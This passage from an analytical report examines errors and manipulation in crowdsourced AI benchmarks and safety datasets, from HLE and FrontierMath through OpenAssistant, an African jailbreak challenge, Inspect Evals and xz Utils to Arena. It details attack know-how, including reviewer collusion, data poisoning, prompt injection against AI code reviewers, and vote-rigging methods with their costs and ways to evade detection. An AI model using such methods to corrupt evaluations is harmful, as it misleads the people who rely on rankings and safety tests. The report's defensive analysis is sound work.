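| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 99% | 84% |

If an organiser repeated the exercise with a much stronger model and equally careful contributors, a much larger share of the test questions would therefore be wrong.

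HLE's numbers fit this account. About 19% of attempts passed the filter, so wrong answer keys were roughly five times as common among the questions that passed as among all attempts. If reviewers then removed sound and faulty questions at the same rate, an initial error rate of only 3–5% would have produced the 15–29% that the organisers and FutureHouse found. This estimate is rough, because some attempts were probably rewordings of earlier ones. The prizes may have made the problem worse. They rewarded questions that the models got wrong, and a contributor who had made a mistake would have taken the models' failure as a sign of success.

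Reviewers have to catch most of the wrong answer keys to make up for the filter's effect. In the example, if they catch half of the wrong keys and reject no sound questions, 21% of the remaining questions still have wrong keys. They have to catch 80% to bring that share below 10%.

A stricter check is to have a second expert answer each surviving question without seeing the answer key, and to keep the question only if the answers match. Suppose this expert solves 70% of the sound questions and agrees with a wrong key 2% of the time. Then only about 1.5% of the questions kept are wrong. But this check discards 30% of the sound questions and takes a great deal of expert time, which is presumably why HLE used five-minute reviews instead.

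### FrontierMath: paid experts, same problem

Epoch AI paid expert mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a collection of original problems, and had experts vet them too. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. In June 2026 the group published a corrected version after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes for the three easier tiers and for Tier 4, which contains the hardest problems:

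| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Remaining | 295 | 43 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |

Epoch AI could repair nearly all of the faulty problems in the lower tiers, but it dropped more than a third of the faulty ones in Tier 4.

An earlier check had looked much more reassuring. According to systems-analysis.ru, an online reference site, a second review of 35 problems found two with wrong answers (about 6%) and six with missing assumptions, so 23% had one fault or the other. Because the sample was so small, the true share with either fault could plausibly have been anywhere from 10% to 40%. Sampling chance could therefore explain most of the gap between the two checks, but the reviewers probably also missed some errors.

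Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical, and reports that scores rose across the board while the models' ranking stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the new version, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Before the revision, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported records of 50% and 38% on the same tiers. The old and new records come from different models, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the rise came from the corrections.

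If no model could score on a faulty problem, the highest possible result on the original Tiers 1–3 was 57%, and GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached 50%. The real maximum was probably higher, because models may have earned marks on some faulty problems, for instance by guessing a missing assumption. Still, someone using the test to judge how much mathematics AI could do would have seen half of it unsolved and underestimated the models. The same fault in a test of dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge useful for building weapons, would make a model look safer than it is.

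The audits of HLE and FrontierMath also differ in who could carry them out. HLE's questions are public, so outsiders found many of the faults. Epoch AI has published only twelve FrontierMath problems, to keep developers from training on the rest. OpenAI, which funded the project, was the outside organisation best placed to notice errors, because it had access to all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3 and to the solutions of 237.

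### Faulty questions and faulty marking

Checking the answer key isn't enough if the question can't be answered or the marking is wrong. Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, has all of these faults, although its problems come from competitions and not from volunteers. For *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had a mathematician read the whole set twice. They edited 647 problems (14.6%), often just to fix the formatting. They tagged 247 as unsuitable for automatic marking against a fixed answer, including 115 that asked for a proof, 61 that depended on a picture and 54 that asked for an estimate.

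One problem asks for the perimeter of a figure that the dataset doesn't include. GPT-5 replied that the figure was missing and asked for it, which was the best possible response, but the automatic marker scored it as wrong.

The mathematician's reading didn't cover the answer keys. Ballon and colleagues found errors in those only when they compared Omni-Judge, the AI marker that came with the original dataset, with a newer marker, GPT-5 mini. The two disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases. The dataset was at fault in 14, including 11 with wrong or incomplete keys. For example, one problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers $(m,n)$ for which $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The key lists four pairs, but $(9,2)$ also works, because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a condition that covers every such pair. Omni-Judge accepted this answer, but GPT-5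 mini marked it wrong because it had been instructed to trust the key.

Leaving out the dataset errors, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements, mostly because it failed to recognise that two expressions were equal. The choice of marker affected some models far more than others. Gemini 3 Pro scored 12 points lower on the hardest problems when marked by Omni-Judge than when marked by GPT-5 mini, and it rose to first place overall when GPT-5 mini did the marking. A volunteer project that contributes its own marking code could produce a false ranking in the same way, even if all its questions were sound.

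### When models check the answer key

AI models now do much of the auditing and are good at finding errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. The final figure was 42%, so the later work must have found errors that the first review had not flagged.

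Models can also find errors in older tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers have used for years and that current models mostly answer correctly. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a study in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Of 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong key, and the answer that the models shared was correct in 61 cases. The models narrowed more than 5,000 questions to a number that people could check by hand, without a specialist spending days on each question.

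Unusually low model confidence may also point to a badly worded question, since Zhai and colleagues found that repairing a faulty question statement raised models' stated confidence by about 2 to 11 points. A wrong answer key should instead show up as several models confidently giving the same answer and all being marked wrong.

Auditing only the questions where a model's answer differs from the key biases the model's score upwards, even if every correction is right. For example, a test of 1,000 questions might have 50 wrong keys. Suppose a model answers 30 of these questions correctly and is marked wrong, but makes the same mistake as the key on the other 20 and gets credit. The audit corrects the 30, which raises the score by 3 percentage points, but misses the 20, which should have lowered it by 2. The expert check of Snapshot Serengeti's photographs had a similar bias.

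Experts can also check a random sample of the undisputed questions, but the sample must be large to rule out even a low error rate. Setting aside MMLU's 69 disputed questions leaves 5,337 others. If experts checked 300 of those others at random and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean about 53 more wrong answer keys. Such a check measures ordinary error and would usually miss a handful of deliberately poisoned questions.

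Models can also influence the corrections. Zhai and colleagues used models to find faults and suggest repairs, though human experts made the final decision and didn't treat agreement between models as proof. If the suggestions swayed the experts, some new keys may just match the answers models tend to give. The results are consistent with this but don't establish it. GPT-5.2 got 52% of the repaired questions right and, by the same arithmetic as before, about 40% of the others. Grok 4.1 got 43% and 24%, while Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on both. The selection filter alone could produce such a gap, because a question with a wrong key could pass the filter without being hard. Some of the uncertain questions may also still have wrong keys, which would lower the scores on the unrepaired questions.

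Experts could largely avoid the problem by writing down their own answer before they see any model's. It would also help if the audit did not use the models that the test will rank, although models from different developers share many mistakes.

### Applying this to safety items

The error rates above don't carry over directly to safety datasets. When an expert disagrees with a contributor's answer to a chemistry question, one of them has usually made a mistake. On the DICES chatbot conversations, the experts disagreed with the crowd's majority 34% of the time, but not all of those disagreements were mistakes.

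HLE-Verified's separate category for uncertain questions would be useful here. An auditor could first check whether the item is clear, then whether the project's written policy settles it, and then whether the label follows the policy. A label that doesn't follow the policy is an error the organisers can correct. An item that the policy doesn't settle belongs in the uncertain group until the organisers decide what the policy should be. Combining the two in one "error rate" would make problems caused by a vague policy look like carelessness by volunteers.

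Models need closer supervision when they audit safety items than when they audit mathematics questions. When a tested model fails a safety item, a reviewing model may classify the request as harmless or the label as too strict, sometimes correctly. But if both models have the same blind spot, the audit will remove the items that reveal it.

Safety projects that collect successful attacks use the same kind of filter as HLE, because they keep whatever made a model fail. In the public prompt injection contest, about 3% of attempts succeeded. Suppose a contest has a true success rate of 3% and its automatic judge wrongly passes 1% of the failed attempts. About 24% of the recorded successes would then be attacks that never worked. If the organisers turned the recorded successes into a test set, almost any model would resist these false ones, so a model that falls for 20% of the real attacks would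 appear to fall for only about 15%.

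## Records of open safety-data projects

Project records show what organisers did while contributions were still arriving, whereas audits count the mistakes that remain in a finished dataset. Three projects have published useful records. OpenAssistant collected conversations for training a chatbot, the African Trust and Safety LLM Challenge collected attacks on language models, and Inspect Evals collects evaluation code. All three received more material than their organisers could read closely, so vetting depended heavily on how much checking they could hand over to volunteers or software.

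### OpenAssistant: volunteers checking volunteers

OpenAssistant's records show in detail how thousands of strangers can check one another's work, though its models are long outdated. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, nearly all written by the project's more than 13,500 volunteers.

The project stored its conversations as trees. An opening prompt forms the root, and a message can have several competing replies, so any path down from the root is a conversation. Nobody had to write a whole one. The website handed out one small task at a time, and each tree went through four stages (the numbers are the settings published with the data, which varied during the project):

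1. Three volunteers reviewed each opening prompt, and a lottery chose which prompts to continue.
2. Other volunteers added replies, playing either the user or the assistant. Three people reviewed each reply.
3. Three people ranked the competing assistant replies to the same message.
4. The tree closed when it reached its target size of nine messages.

The lottery existed because writing prompts was the most popular task. When the data was released, 52,159 of the 66,497 trees were still single prompts waiting for selection. The lottery also gave some accidental protection, since anyone who wanted a particular prompt in the dataset had only about a one in five chance of seeing it continued, though they could improve their chances by submitting many versions.

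Reviewers could flag a message as spam, and the website deleted any reply that collected more than four red flags. Labels such as "hate speech" went to a human moderator instead. Automatic deletion saves moderators a lot of work, but one person with five accounts could delete any reply. Flags on an opening prompt could end the whole conversation tree.

Getting bad material accepted took even fewer accounts. A message needed an acceptance score of 0.6, so if the score was the share of reviewers who approved, two of the three were enough. Suppose a share $f$ of all reviewers collude and the website assigns reviewers at random. The colluders then hold at least two of the three places with probability

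$$3f^2(1-f) + f^3$$

which is 2.8% when a tenth of the reviewers collude and 10.4% when a fifth do. A group that wanted one specific message accepted would probably fail, but a group that submitted hundreds would get some through.

### Points, the Trollboard and merged rankings

Volunteers earned points and competed on leaderboards. They received many of the points for an assistant reply only after other people judged that it wasn't spam and ranked it highly, and a reply could also lose points. This makes spam less rewarding, since submitting a reply earns little by itself. However, friends can approve one another's work, which is also a weakness of the simplest peer prediction payments.

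Moderators also had their own leaderboard, the "Trollboard", which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received. It let a few moderators detect trolls manually by examining a user's whole record at once, which may reveal a pattern that no single message would. Kilcher and colleagues call it effective but don't say how many trolls it caught or how many innocent users appeared on it. An honest volunteer with unpopular opinions could rank high on it, while colluders who approved one another's messages might never appear.

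The project combined the three people's rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, also known as ranked pairs. The method counts how many people prefer each reply in every possible pair, then accepts the results in order of strength, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. Suppose nine people rank replies A, B and C. Four choose the order A, B, C, three choose B, C, A, and two choose C, A, B. The pairwise results are:

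| Pair | Votes | What the method does |
|---|---|---|
| B over C | 7–2 | Accepts it first |
| A over B | 6–3 | Accepts it second |
| C over A | 5–4 | Skips it, because A is already ahead of B and B ahead of C |

The final order is A, B, C. Tideman's method is a sensible way to resolve a circular result, but it assumes that all nine people voted honestly. The published settings allowed at most two replies to each message, and with two replies the method is just a majority vote among three people. A single dishonest voter then decides every pair on which the other two disagree.

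A small number of very active volunteers supplied a significant proportion of the data. The published settings limited each person to eight unfinished tasks at a time but didn't cap their total contribution. Kilcher and colleagues worry that the most active people's values are over-represented. Heavy contributors are also a security concern. Someone who wrote 0.5% of the 69,614 assistant messages would have supplied about 350, more than the roughly 250 poisoned documents that backdoored models in the experiments mentioned earlier. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because chat messages and documents are different kinds of training examples, but a percentage limit could still let through a dangerous number of examples.

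### What OpenAssistant didn't measure

To test their moderation, Kilcher and colleagues ran Detoxify, an automatic toxicity detector, on 3,422 deleted messages and 71,359 retained ones. The deleted messages had an average obscenity score of 1.97%, compared with 0.57% for the retained ones. For sexually explicit content, the averages were 1.39% and 0.18%. They present this as evidence that moderation worked.

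The deleted messages were worse than average, but the published averages are little help in estimating how much bad material the moderators missed. If the obscenity scores were true probabilities, about 67 deleted messages and 410 retained ones would be obscene, so moderation would have removed only 14% of the obscene messages. The true share is probably higher, because a detector gives even harmless messages a small score and these add up over 71,359 messages, but the published averages can't rule out 14%. Even the deleted messages scored low on toxicity, so most must have been deleted for other reasons, such as factual errors.

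The paper reports no test in which the organisers planted messages they knew to be bad, which would have given a direct answer. It also doesn't report how often reviewers agreed or how well the system handled coordinated accounts. The project banned people it caught pasting in ChatGPT's answers but has no estimate of how much of that text remained.

OpenAssistant published a separate file of the messages it had removed as spam, so outsiders can check the deletions as well as the finished dataset. Few other projects in this field allow this.

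### The African challenge: from pasted evidence to re-running

OpenAssistant's reviewers had to judge whether a message was good. When a contributor claims that a prompt breaks a model, organisers can test the claim much more directly, but the African Trust and Safety LLM Challenge did not do this at first.

The GSMA, the trade association for mobile phone operators, launched The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge with Zindi, a platform for data science competitions (GSMA, 2026). Anyone could enter, and the prizes totalled $5,000 (Zindi, 2026). The rules banned multiple accounts, and top winners had to show identification, proof of residence and a letter from their bank. These identity checks are strong, but they apply only to people who want to collect a prize, so someone who only wanted to put bad items in the dataset would not face them.

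Every attack had to include a prompt, its English translation, the model's response and labels for the type of attack and harm. Participants ran the model themselves and pasted its response into a file. In *Scoring Update* (2026), posted four days after the challenge opened, an organiser with the username meganomaly announced stricter checks on whether these responses were believable. One participant replied that an invented response had already passed the automatic scorer. Another complained that working attacks had scored zero because their prompts contained special characters. If both were right, tuning the scorer for plausibility would not reliably fix these errors. A third participant proposed the obvious solution of having the organisers run every prompt on their own machines.

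The original rules said only that the organisers might re-test selected attacks. By 13 April, in *Feedback on Final Evaluation* (2026), they were promising to re-run attacks and count only the failures that reproduced. *Final Scores Are Live* (2026) describes the procedure they eventually used:

1. **Validation** removed attacks with missing labels, a faulty structure, or an unsupported language or model.
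2. **Deduplication** used software that compares meaning across languages. It removed thousands of repeated or barely changed prompts, including copies of the organisers' own sample.
3. **Scoring** by two language models, Aya Expanse and Qwen 2.5, gave each attack up to 20 points for its validity, the evidence of failure, correct classification and originality or cultural relevance. A third model, Claude Sonnet, settled disagreements.
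4. **Re-running** kept only prompts that reliably made the target model misbehave again.

The organisers received 42,329 attacks and kept 4,216, about 10%. Participants often submitted several revisions of the same file, and the organisers haven't said how many attacks failed at each step, so the other 90% can't be assumed to be dishonest or useless. Of the 320 participants, 307 have at least one item in the final benchmark.

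Attacks were scored before they were re-run, so a real attack with poorly presented evidence could be eliminated untested. Re-running them first would have taken more computing time, but it might have been feasible because some of the target models were tiny by current standards.

### Why re-running needs no trust, and what it biases

Someone who submits an attack claims that a certain prompt causes a certain model to give an unsafe reply. The organisers could test this claim without knowing anything about the submitter, because they had the prompt and anyone could download the target models. A hundred false accounts that all submit the same invented response would fail this test just as one would, a protection that no method of combining votes provides.

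Somebody must still decide whether the new reply is unsafe. A judge that misunderstands Hausa may make the same mistake each time the organisers repeat the attack, so repetition doesn't correct the error. In April the organisers said humans would do the final evaluation, but their account in May describes AI judges and mentions no human reviewers. Re-running the attack also can't confirm that a participant chose the right category of harm or that the English translation is accurate.

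The requirement to reproduce reliably also shapes the benchmark. If an attack works with probability $q$ each time, and the organisers keep it only when it works in all of $r$ runs, it survives with probability $q^r$. The organisers haven't published their value of $r$, but with three runs the results would be:

| Chance of working on each run | Chance of surviving three runs | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts |
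|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 12.5% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 88% |

An attack that works one time in ten would almost never enter the benchmark, although a patient attacker could succeed with it. A looser rule, such as at least one success in ten runs, would keep more of these attacks but would give an unreliable judge ten chances to make a mistake.

An attack submitted in good faith that works reliably on one computer can fail on another. One participant asked which software version, numerical precision and randomness setting the organisers would use, noting that a model's replies can vary between setups even with randomness turned off. The thread contains no answer. Publishing the exact setup at the start would have let people test their attacks under the same conditions.

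The choice of target models probably matters most. Zindi listed a specific model for each language, such as N-ATLaS for Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo. These three languages account for 45% of the items in GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*. Participants had little reason to submit any kind of attack that N-ATLaS resisted, even if it might work well on other models. InkubaLM, the listed model for Zulu and Afrikaans, has only 0.4 billion parameters, so an attack that works on it may fail on a larger model.

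Re-running also rejected prompts when the model's reply was too garbled to count as harmful. That is reasonable for each item, but it leaves the fewest tests for languages whose available models are worst. Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo make up 78.4% of the benchmark. Ten of its 18 languages have to share the last 5% with mixed-language prompts, which is about 210 items altogether. (The number of people who speak each language and entered the challenge must explain some of this too.)

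The benchmark is therefore best understood as a collection of known failures. It can't show how often models fail in Hausa compared with English. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* notes that the benchmark's publishers released no failure rates for any model.

### Inspect Evals: from reviewing code to listing it

Contributed code is harder to check than a prompt, because a successful run doesn't prove that it measures the right thing. Inspect Evals began in May 2024 as a set of examples for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. Later that year, the institute invited the public to contribute new evaluations and reported that it had already accepted some from more than a dozen users.

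*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes a thorough early review process. In five-week groups, a project manager supervised five to ten volunteer engineers, who mostly converted published evaluations to run on the Inspect framework. Each volunteer wrote a plan for the manager and a peer to review, and pairs of volunteers tested each other's code. Reviewers also read records of test runs to check that models hadn't failed because of a broken tool or passed by exploiting a loophole.

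Finally, contributors ran the new code on a leading model and compared its score with the original result. A difference of more than 5% required an investigation. This test is useful for catching ordinary programming errors, but cost often restricted it to a random subset, with a maximum of $100 or 10–20% of the data. If a model's true score on a 500-item test is 50%, its score on a random subset of 50 items would differ by more than five points about half the time by chance alone. If the contributed code mishandled five of the 500 items, the subset would contain none of them 59% of the time. The check therefore raises many false alarms and would usually miss a small, deliberate change.

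Abbas and colleagues also warn that a central repository can spread an error to everyone who uses it. That makes review valuable, but there wasn't enough of it. In a September 2025 appeal for funds, Arcadia Impact, the London organisation that maintains the repository, estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineers' time to answer most contributors promptly and expected to have fewer than 45. It had asked for the equivalent of three full-time staff and received 1.2. Arcadia Impact had an obvious reason to stress the shortage because it was asking for money, and several contributors quoted in the appeal praised the speed of reviews. But other users said they didn't trust some evaluations and were repeating the quality checks themselves.

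By May 2026 the collection had grown to more than 120 evaluations. On 8 May, as Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains, the project stopped accepting code for new ones. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to it. The maintainers decided that full quality checks for every submission created too much friction and couldn't keep pace with growth. Inspect Evals now applies three levels of control:

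| Effect | Checks |
|---|---|
| Blocks the entry, with no override | No more than ten new entries at once; a complete, correctly formatted file; a public repository; an exact version of the code (a "pinned commit"); no duplicate names |
| Blocks the entry unless a maintainer overrides it | An AI review of whether the evaluation exists and appears able to run, whether its description is accurate, and whether the code is a security risk |
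| Informs people without blocking | A warning about similar existing evaluations; most checks of quality, including validity and scoring |

Each entry is pinned to one saved version of the code. Git, the software that stores the code's history, gives every version a 40-character identifier calculated from its contents. Changing the code changes the identifier, so an author can't pass review and then quietly replace the approved version. To update the entry, the author must submit the new identifier, which triggers another AI review.

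But pinned code may download other files when it runs, such as a dataset that its owner can still change. *About the Register* says authors must pin these files too, yet the submission guide doesn't list that requirement or include it among the automatic checks. The guide also exempts some changes from AI review, including updates to an evaluation's reported results and to the list of people reviewers notify before accepting changes. Human reviewers still see these changes, but both seem important enough for the full check.

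The AI review looks for malicious behaviour, such as code that runs model-written programs without isolating them from the user's computer. Inspect Evals doesn't publish how often the review misses a threat or raises a false alarm. A language model that reads a contributor's code could also be vulnerable to instructions hidden in that code, as the agents in the public prompt injection contest were to hidden instructions.

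Most importantly, none of the blocking checks shows that an evaluation gives correct scores. The register has moved much of the work of checking this from maintainers to users, who were already complaining about it. If a proper check takes ten hours and 20 organisations each do their own, they spend 200 hours on work that one trusted reviewer could do in ten. Publishing the results of quality checks should reduce this duplication if users read them.

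The older evaluations remain in the central repository, and Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* still welcomes outside corrections to them. Contributors may use AI to write code, but a human must review and test it before submission. A small but false correction to a widely used evaluation could do more damage than a worthless new entry that nobody runs, so corrections need at least as much attention as the register.

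### xz Utils: what two years of good work can hide

Maintainers can override the AI security review, so the system depends on who becomes a maintainer. Most open projects promote people who have done good work for a long time. A patient attacker can exploit that policy, as happened with xz Utils, a file compression tool used in many versions of the Linux operating system.

According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless change in October 2021 and many useful ones afterwards. Lasse Collin, who ran xz as an unpaid hobby, was short of time. He began receiving emails under two other names, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, that complained about slow progress and urged him to hand over control. The pressure continued even after he replied that he had long-term mental health problems. The email addresses used appear nowhere else, so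 Kumar and Ens were probably false identities created for this purpose.

The pressure worked, and by the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly. In March 2023 they published their first release. They also redirected reports from an automatic bug-finding service to themselves. In February 2024, after more than two years of apparently good work, they added a backdoor that let an attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in. Andres Freund, a developer outside the project, discovered it the following month, after test versions of some major Linux systems had included it.

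Jia Tan's record was long and mostly genuine, so a reputation score based on past contributions would have been high. Colluders who answer gold items honestly create the same problem, but this attack took years instead of hours. The false supporters also made one person's goal look like the community's. A project that promotes people because other users recommend them should check that those users are real.

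The places where Jia Tan hid the backdoor are also relevant to evaluation code. Part of it was in binary files that looked like ordinary test data, which reviewers can't easily read. Many evaluations also include large data files that nobody inspects line by line. The script that activated the backdoor was in the packaged release but not in the public repository. Inspect Evals' users copy a pinned version of the repository, so they would not have received that script. However, an attacker who expected this could have hidden the script somewhere else, and a pinned version keeps any malicious code it already contains.

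One case can't show how often such attacks happen. The timeline describes this one as apparently the first serious known attack on widely used open source software, which suggests that such attacks are rare or that most go unnoticed. Few attackers would spend two years on a single AI evaluation, but infiltrating a small project with one tired maintainer might take only a few weeks.

A second maintainer should approve any security override and any change to who receives bug reports, and long service shouldn't exempt anyone from review. These rules take more of the reviewers' time, which is already the scarcest resource in most of these projects.

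### Who should be allowed to contribute?

Openness is most justified where outsiders have knowledge that the organisers lack. GSMA argues, very plausibly, that Africa's many languages and local risks expose weaknesses that conventional tests miss. The benchmark contains roughly 600 attacks in Yoruba, which a team of English speakers couldn't have written or even checked. OpenAssistant similarly reached 35 languages through volunteers.

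The evidence for a practical benefit is thinner. Nobody has published a comparison between the African attacks and ones written by a small, carefully selected team, so it isn't clear how many new weaknesses the crowd discovered. Open entry also doesn't guarantee diversity. English and Spanish dominate OpenAssistant, and Kilcher and colleagues attribute the amount of Spanish to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89% were men and the median age was 26. Respondents were only about 2% of the volunteers, and the project recruited them through its chat server, but a similar imbalance among the rest wouldn't be surprising. Organisers who need contributions from particular groups, such as older women or Wolof speakers, have to recruit them directly.

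The main argument for restriction is that review capacity is limited. Spending five minutes reviewing each of the African challenge's 42,329 attacks would take more than 3,500 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. Humanity's Last Exam shows that many mistakes get through even with five minutes per question. Submitting an item takes much less effort than checking one, and AI has made submitting even easier.

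GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) reports that some software projects now accept contributions only by invitation, while others score contributors' reputations or let trusted members vouch for newcomers. GitHub acknowledges that such restrictions can harm honest first-time contributors most. They would have hurt OpenAssistant, where 111 of the 270 people surveyed had never contributed to a community project. A vouching system would probably also have admitted Jia Tan, who earned the trust of the XZ Utils maintainer before planting a backdoor in the software.

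Where organisers can test a contribution directly, as with attack prompts, they have little reason to restrict who submits it, and they can limit the number of submissions to keep testing manageable. For labels that judge whether something is offensive, it makes more sense to recruit known people from the groups whose views the project needs. Evaluation code falls between the two, because running it tests only part of what matters. In all three cases, organisers can leave submission open and still restrict who can approve, override or delete contributions.

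## Simulated attacks and live tests: vote rigging, trolls and machine-written answers

Organisers can check an attack prompt by running it again, but they can't check a preference for one answer over another that way, so they can only judge whether the vote looks honest. Researchers have tested how well this works, mostly by adding simulated false votes or labels to real data.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

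Arena hides the names of the two models until the visitor has voted, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains. Visitors can vote for either answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported that the site's early votes agreed well with experts' judgements.

The ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a single score $R$. On Arena's scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

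$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

This is the same curve that reward models use, in different units. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time.

Arena originally used online Elo scores, which change after every vote. The winner gains $K(1-P)$ points, where $P$ was its predicted chance of winning, and the loser loses the same number. *SlopBench* (2026), which runs a small arena for spotting repetitive AI writing, sets $K$ at 32. With that setting, a model with a 100-point lead gains 11.5 points if it wins the next vote and loses 20.5 if it doesn't.

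Arena later switched to fitting all the votes at once, choosing the scores that make the recorded results most probable. Under this method, each vote matters less as votes accumulate. If a model has won half of its 20,000 votes against equally strong opponents, and the opponents' scores are held fixed, one extra win raises its score by about 0.02 points and 1,000 extra wins raise it by 17. A similar model with 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on Arena's leaderboard, needs 50 extra wins to gain 17 points.

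*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) notes that Arena's top model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 56 points. If the models between them were evenly spaced, a 17-point difference would span five places.

### Recognising the hidden models

Hiding the models' names protects the ranking only if voters can't recognise a model from its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that they often can. An attacker chooses the prompts, so they can collect the models' answers in advance and train a simple program to recognise one model's style. With the best prompts, the program was right more than 95% of the time for most of the 22 models tested. *InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) found that simple word statistics identified three newer models less reliably, 71–89% of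 the time on Arena prompts, but a more sophisticated detector still exceeded 90%.

Huang and colleagues then simulated an attacker on about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker voted only when the program recognised the target model, and skipped every other comparison. These are some of the results:

| Change in the target's rank | Votes it already had | False votes needed | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
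| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

They conclude that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. Among the top five models, this held for six of the eight possible one-place moves, while the other two took 1,236 and 3,125 votes. The number of prompts is more useful to a defender than the number of votes, because the target appears so rarely that the attacker has to submit dozens of prompts for every vote, and a site can notice 45,000 prompts more easily than 696 votes.

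### Votes on other models

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker can promote a target model by rigging comparisons that don't include it. Bradley-Terry scores are relative. If the target beats model B 60% of the time, those votes place it about 70 points above B, so false votes that raise B also tend to raise the target. False votes against the target's closest rivals also help its ranking.

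Min and colleagues' simulations also used about 1.7 million historical votes. An attacker who knew every model's name and cast 20,000 false votes raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with about four when voting only on comparisons that included the target. Even when the target never appeared in the attacker's comparisons, it rose five or six places. Min and colleagues say hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. They count every comparison as a vote, including any the attacker skips, so their vote counts are comparable with Huang and colleagues' prompt counts, not Huang and colleagues' vote counts.

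A more realistic test covered 25 models and about 23,000 historical votes, and used a trained program to guess which models had written the answers. The target model rose three to five places on average, depending on the method. An attacker who could recognise only the target, but always did so correctly, raised it about two places. A volunteer project's leaderboard is likely to be closer to this size than to Arena's.

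### What the defences cost an attacker

When Huang and colleagues published their study, Arena already had bot protection, limits on how often people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. It also discarded votes if an answer revealed the model's name. As a result of their work, it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a Google service for telling people from bots. They estimate the cost of an attack as

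$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts and votes the attacker needs, $m$ is the number each account can make, and each $c$ is a price. With no defences, one account is enough and nearly the whole cost is the program that recognises the target, about $440.

If the site requires a phone number and blocks each account after 100 prompts, an attack that needs 45,000 prompts takes 450 accounts. At $3 per phone number, roughly the price in the Community Notes study, those accounts would cost $1,350, which is trivial for an AI company. Refusing repeated prompts looks like a much stronger defense, because Huang and colleagues put the cost of preparing for each new prompt at about $2.20, or $99,000 for 45,000 prompts. However, Min and colleagues' program still worked on prompts it hadn't seen in training,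 so an attacker might avoid most of this cost.

Sites can also look for unusual voters. Huang and colleagues propose a statistical test that flags a voter if an honest person would vote that unusually less than 1% of the time, so it would wrongly flag about 1,000 of every 100,000 honest voters. The test catches attackers who vote at random when the target is absent, but misses those who follow the public ranking. The site could catch them too by publishing slightly inaccurate rankings, though that would also mislead honest readers. In Min and colleagues' tests, an attacker who voted normally about 20% of the time cut the detection rate to 20% and kept more than 85% of the gain.

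Min and colleagues also tried discarding improbable votes. At the strictest setting, they threw out any vote for a model whose predicted chance of winning was below 30%, and the attacker's gain fell from ten places to six. But this filter also discards votes from honest people who prefer the weaker model's answer. If a model truly wins 75% of its comparisons with another, the filter deletes the other 25%, and the model appears to win every time.

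### Skewing a ranking with honest votes

These defences are designed to detect dishonest voters, but a ranking can be wrong even if every vote is sincere. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of causing such errors, using about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models.

Voters can raise their favourite model's rank by asking many questions of a kind it handles unusually well. Adding up to 10,000 real results in a favourable language raised some models by as much as 15 places, including one that rose from 33rd to 18th through prompts in Hungarian. Developers can also enter extra models that beat the favourite's rivals but lose to the favourite. Ten such entries raised one model by 15 places, though the usual gain was between one and seven. With both methods together, the largest gain was 45 places, but only nine of the models rose by more than ten.

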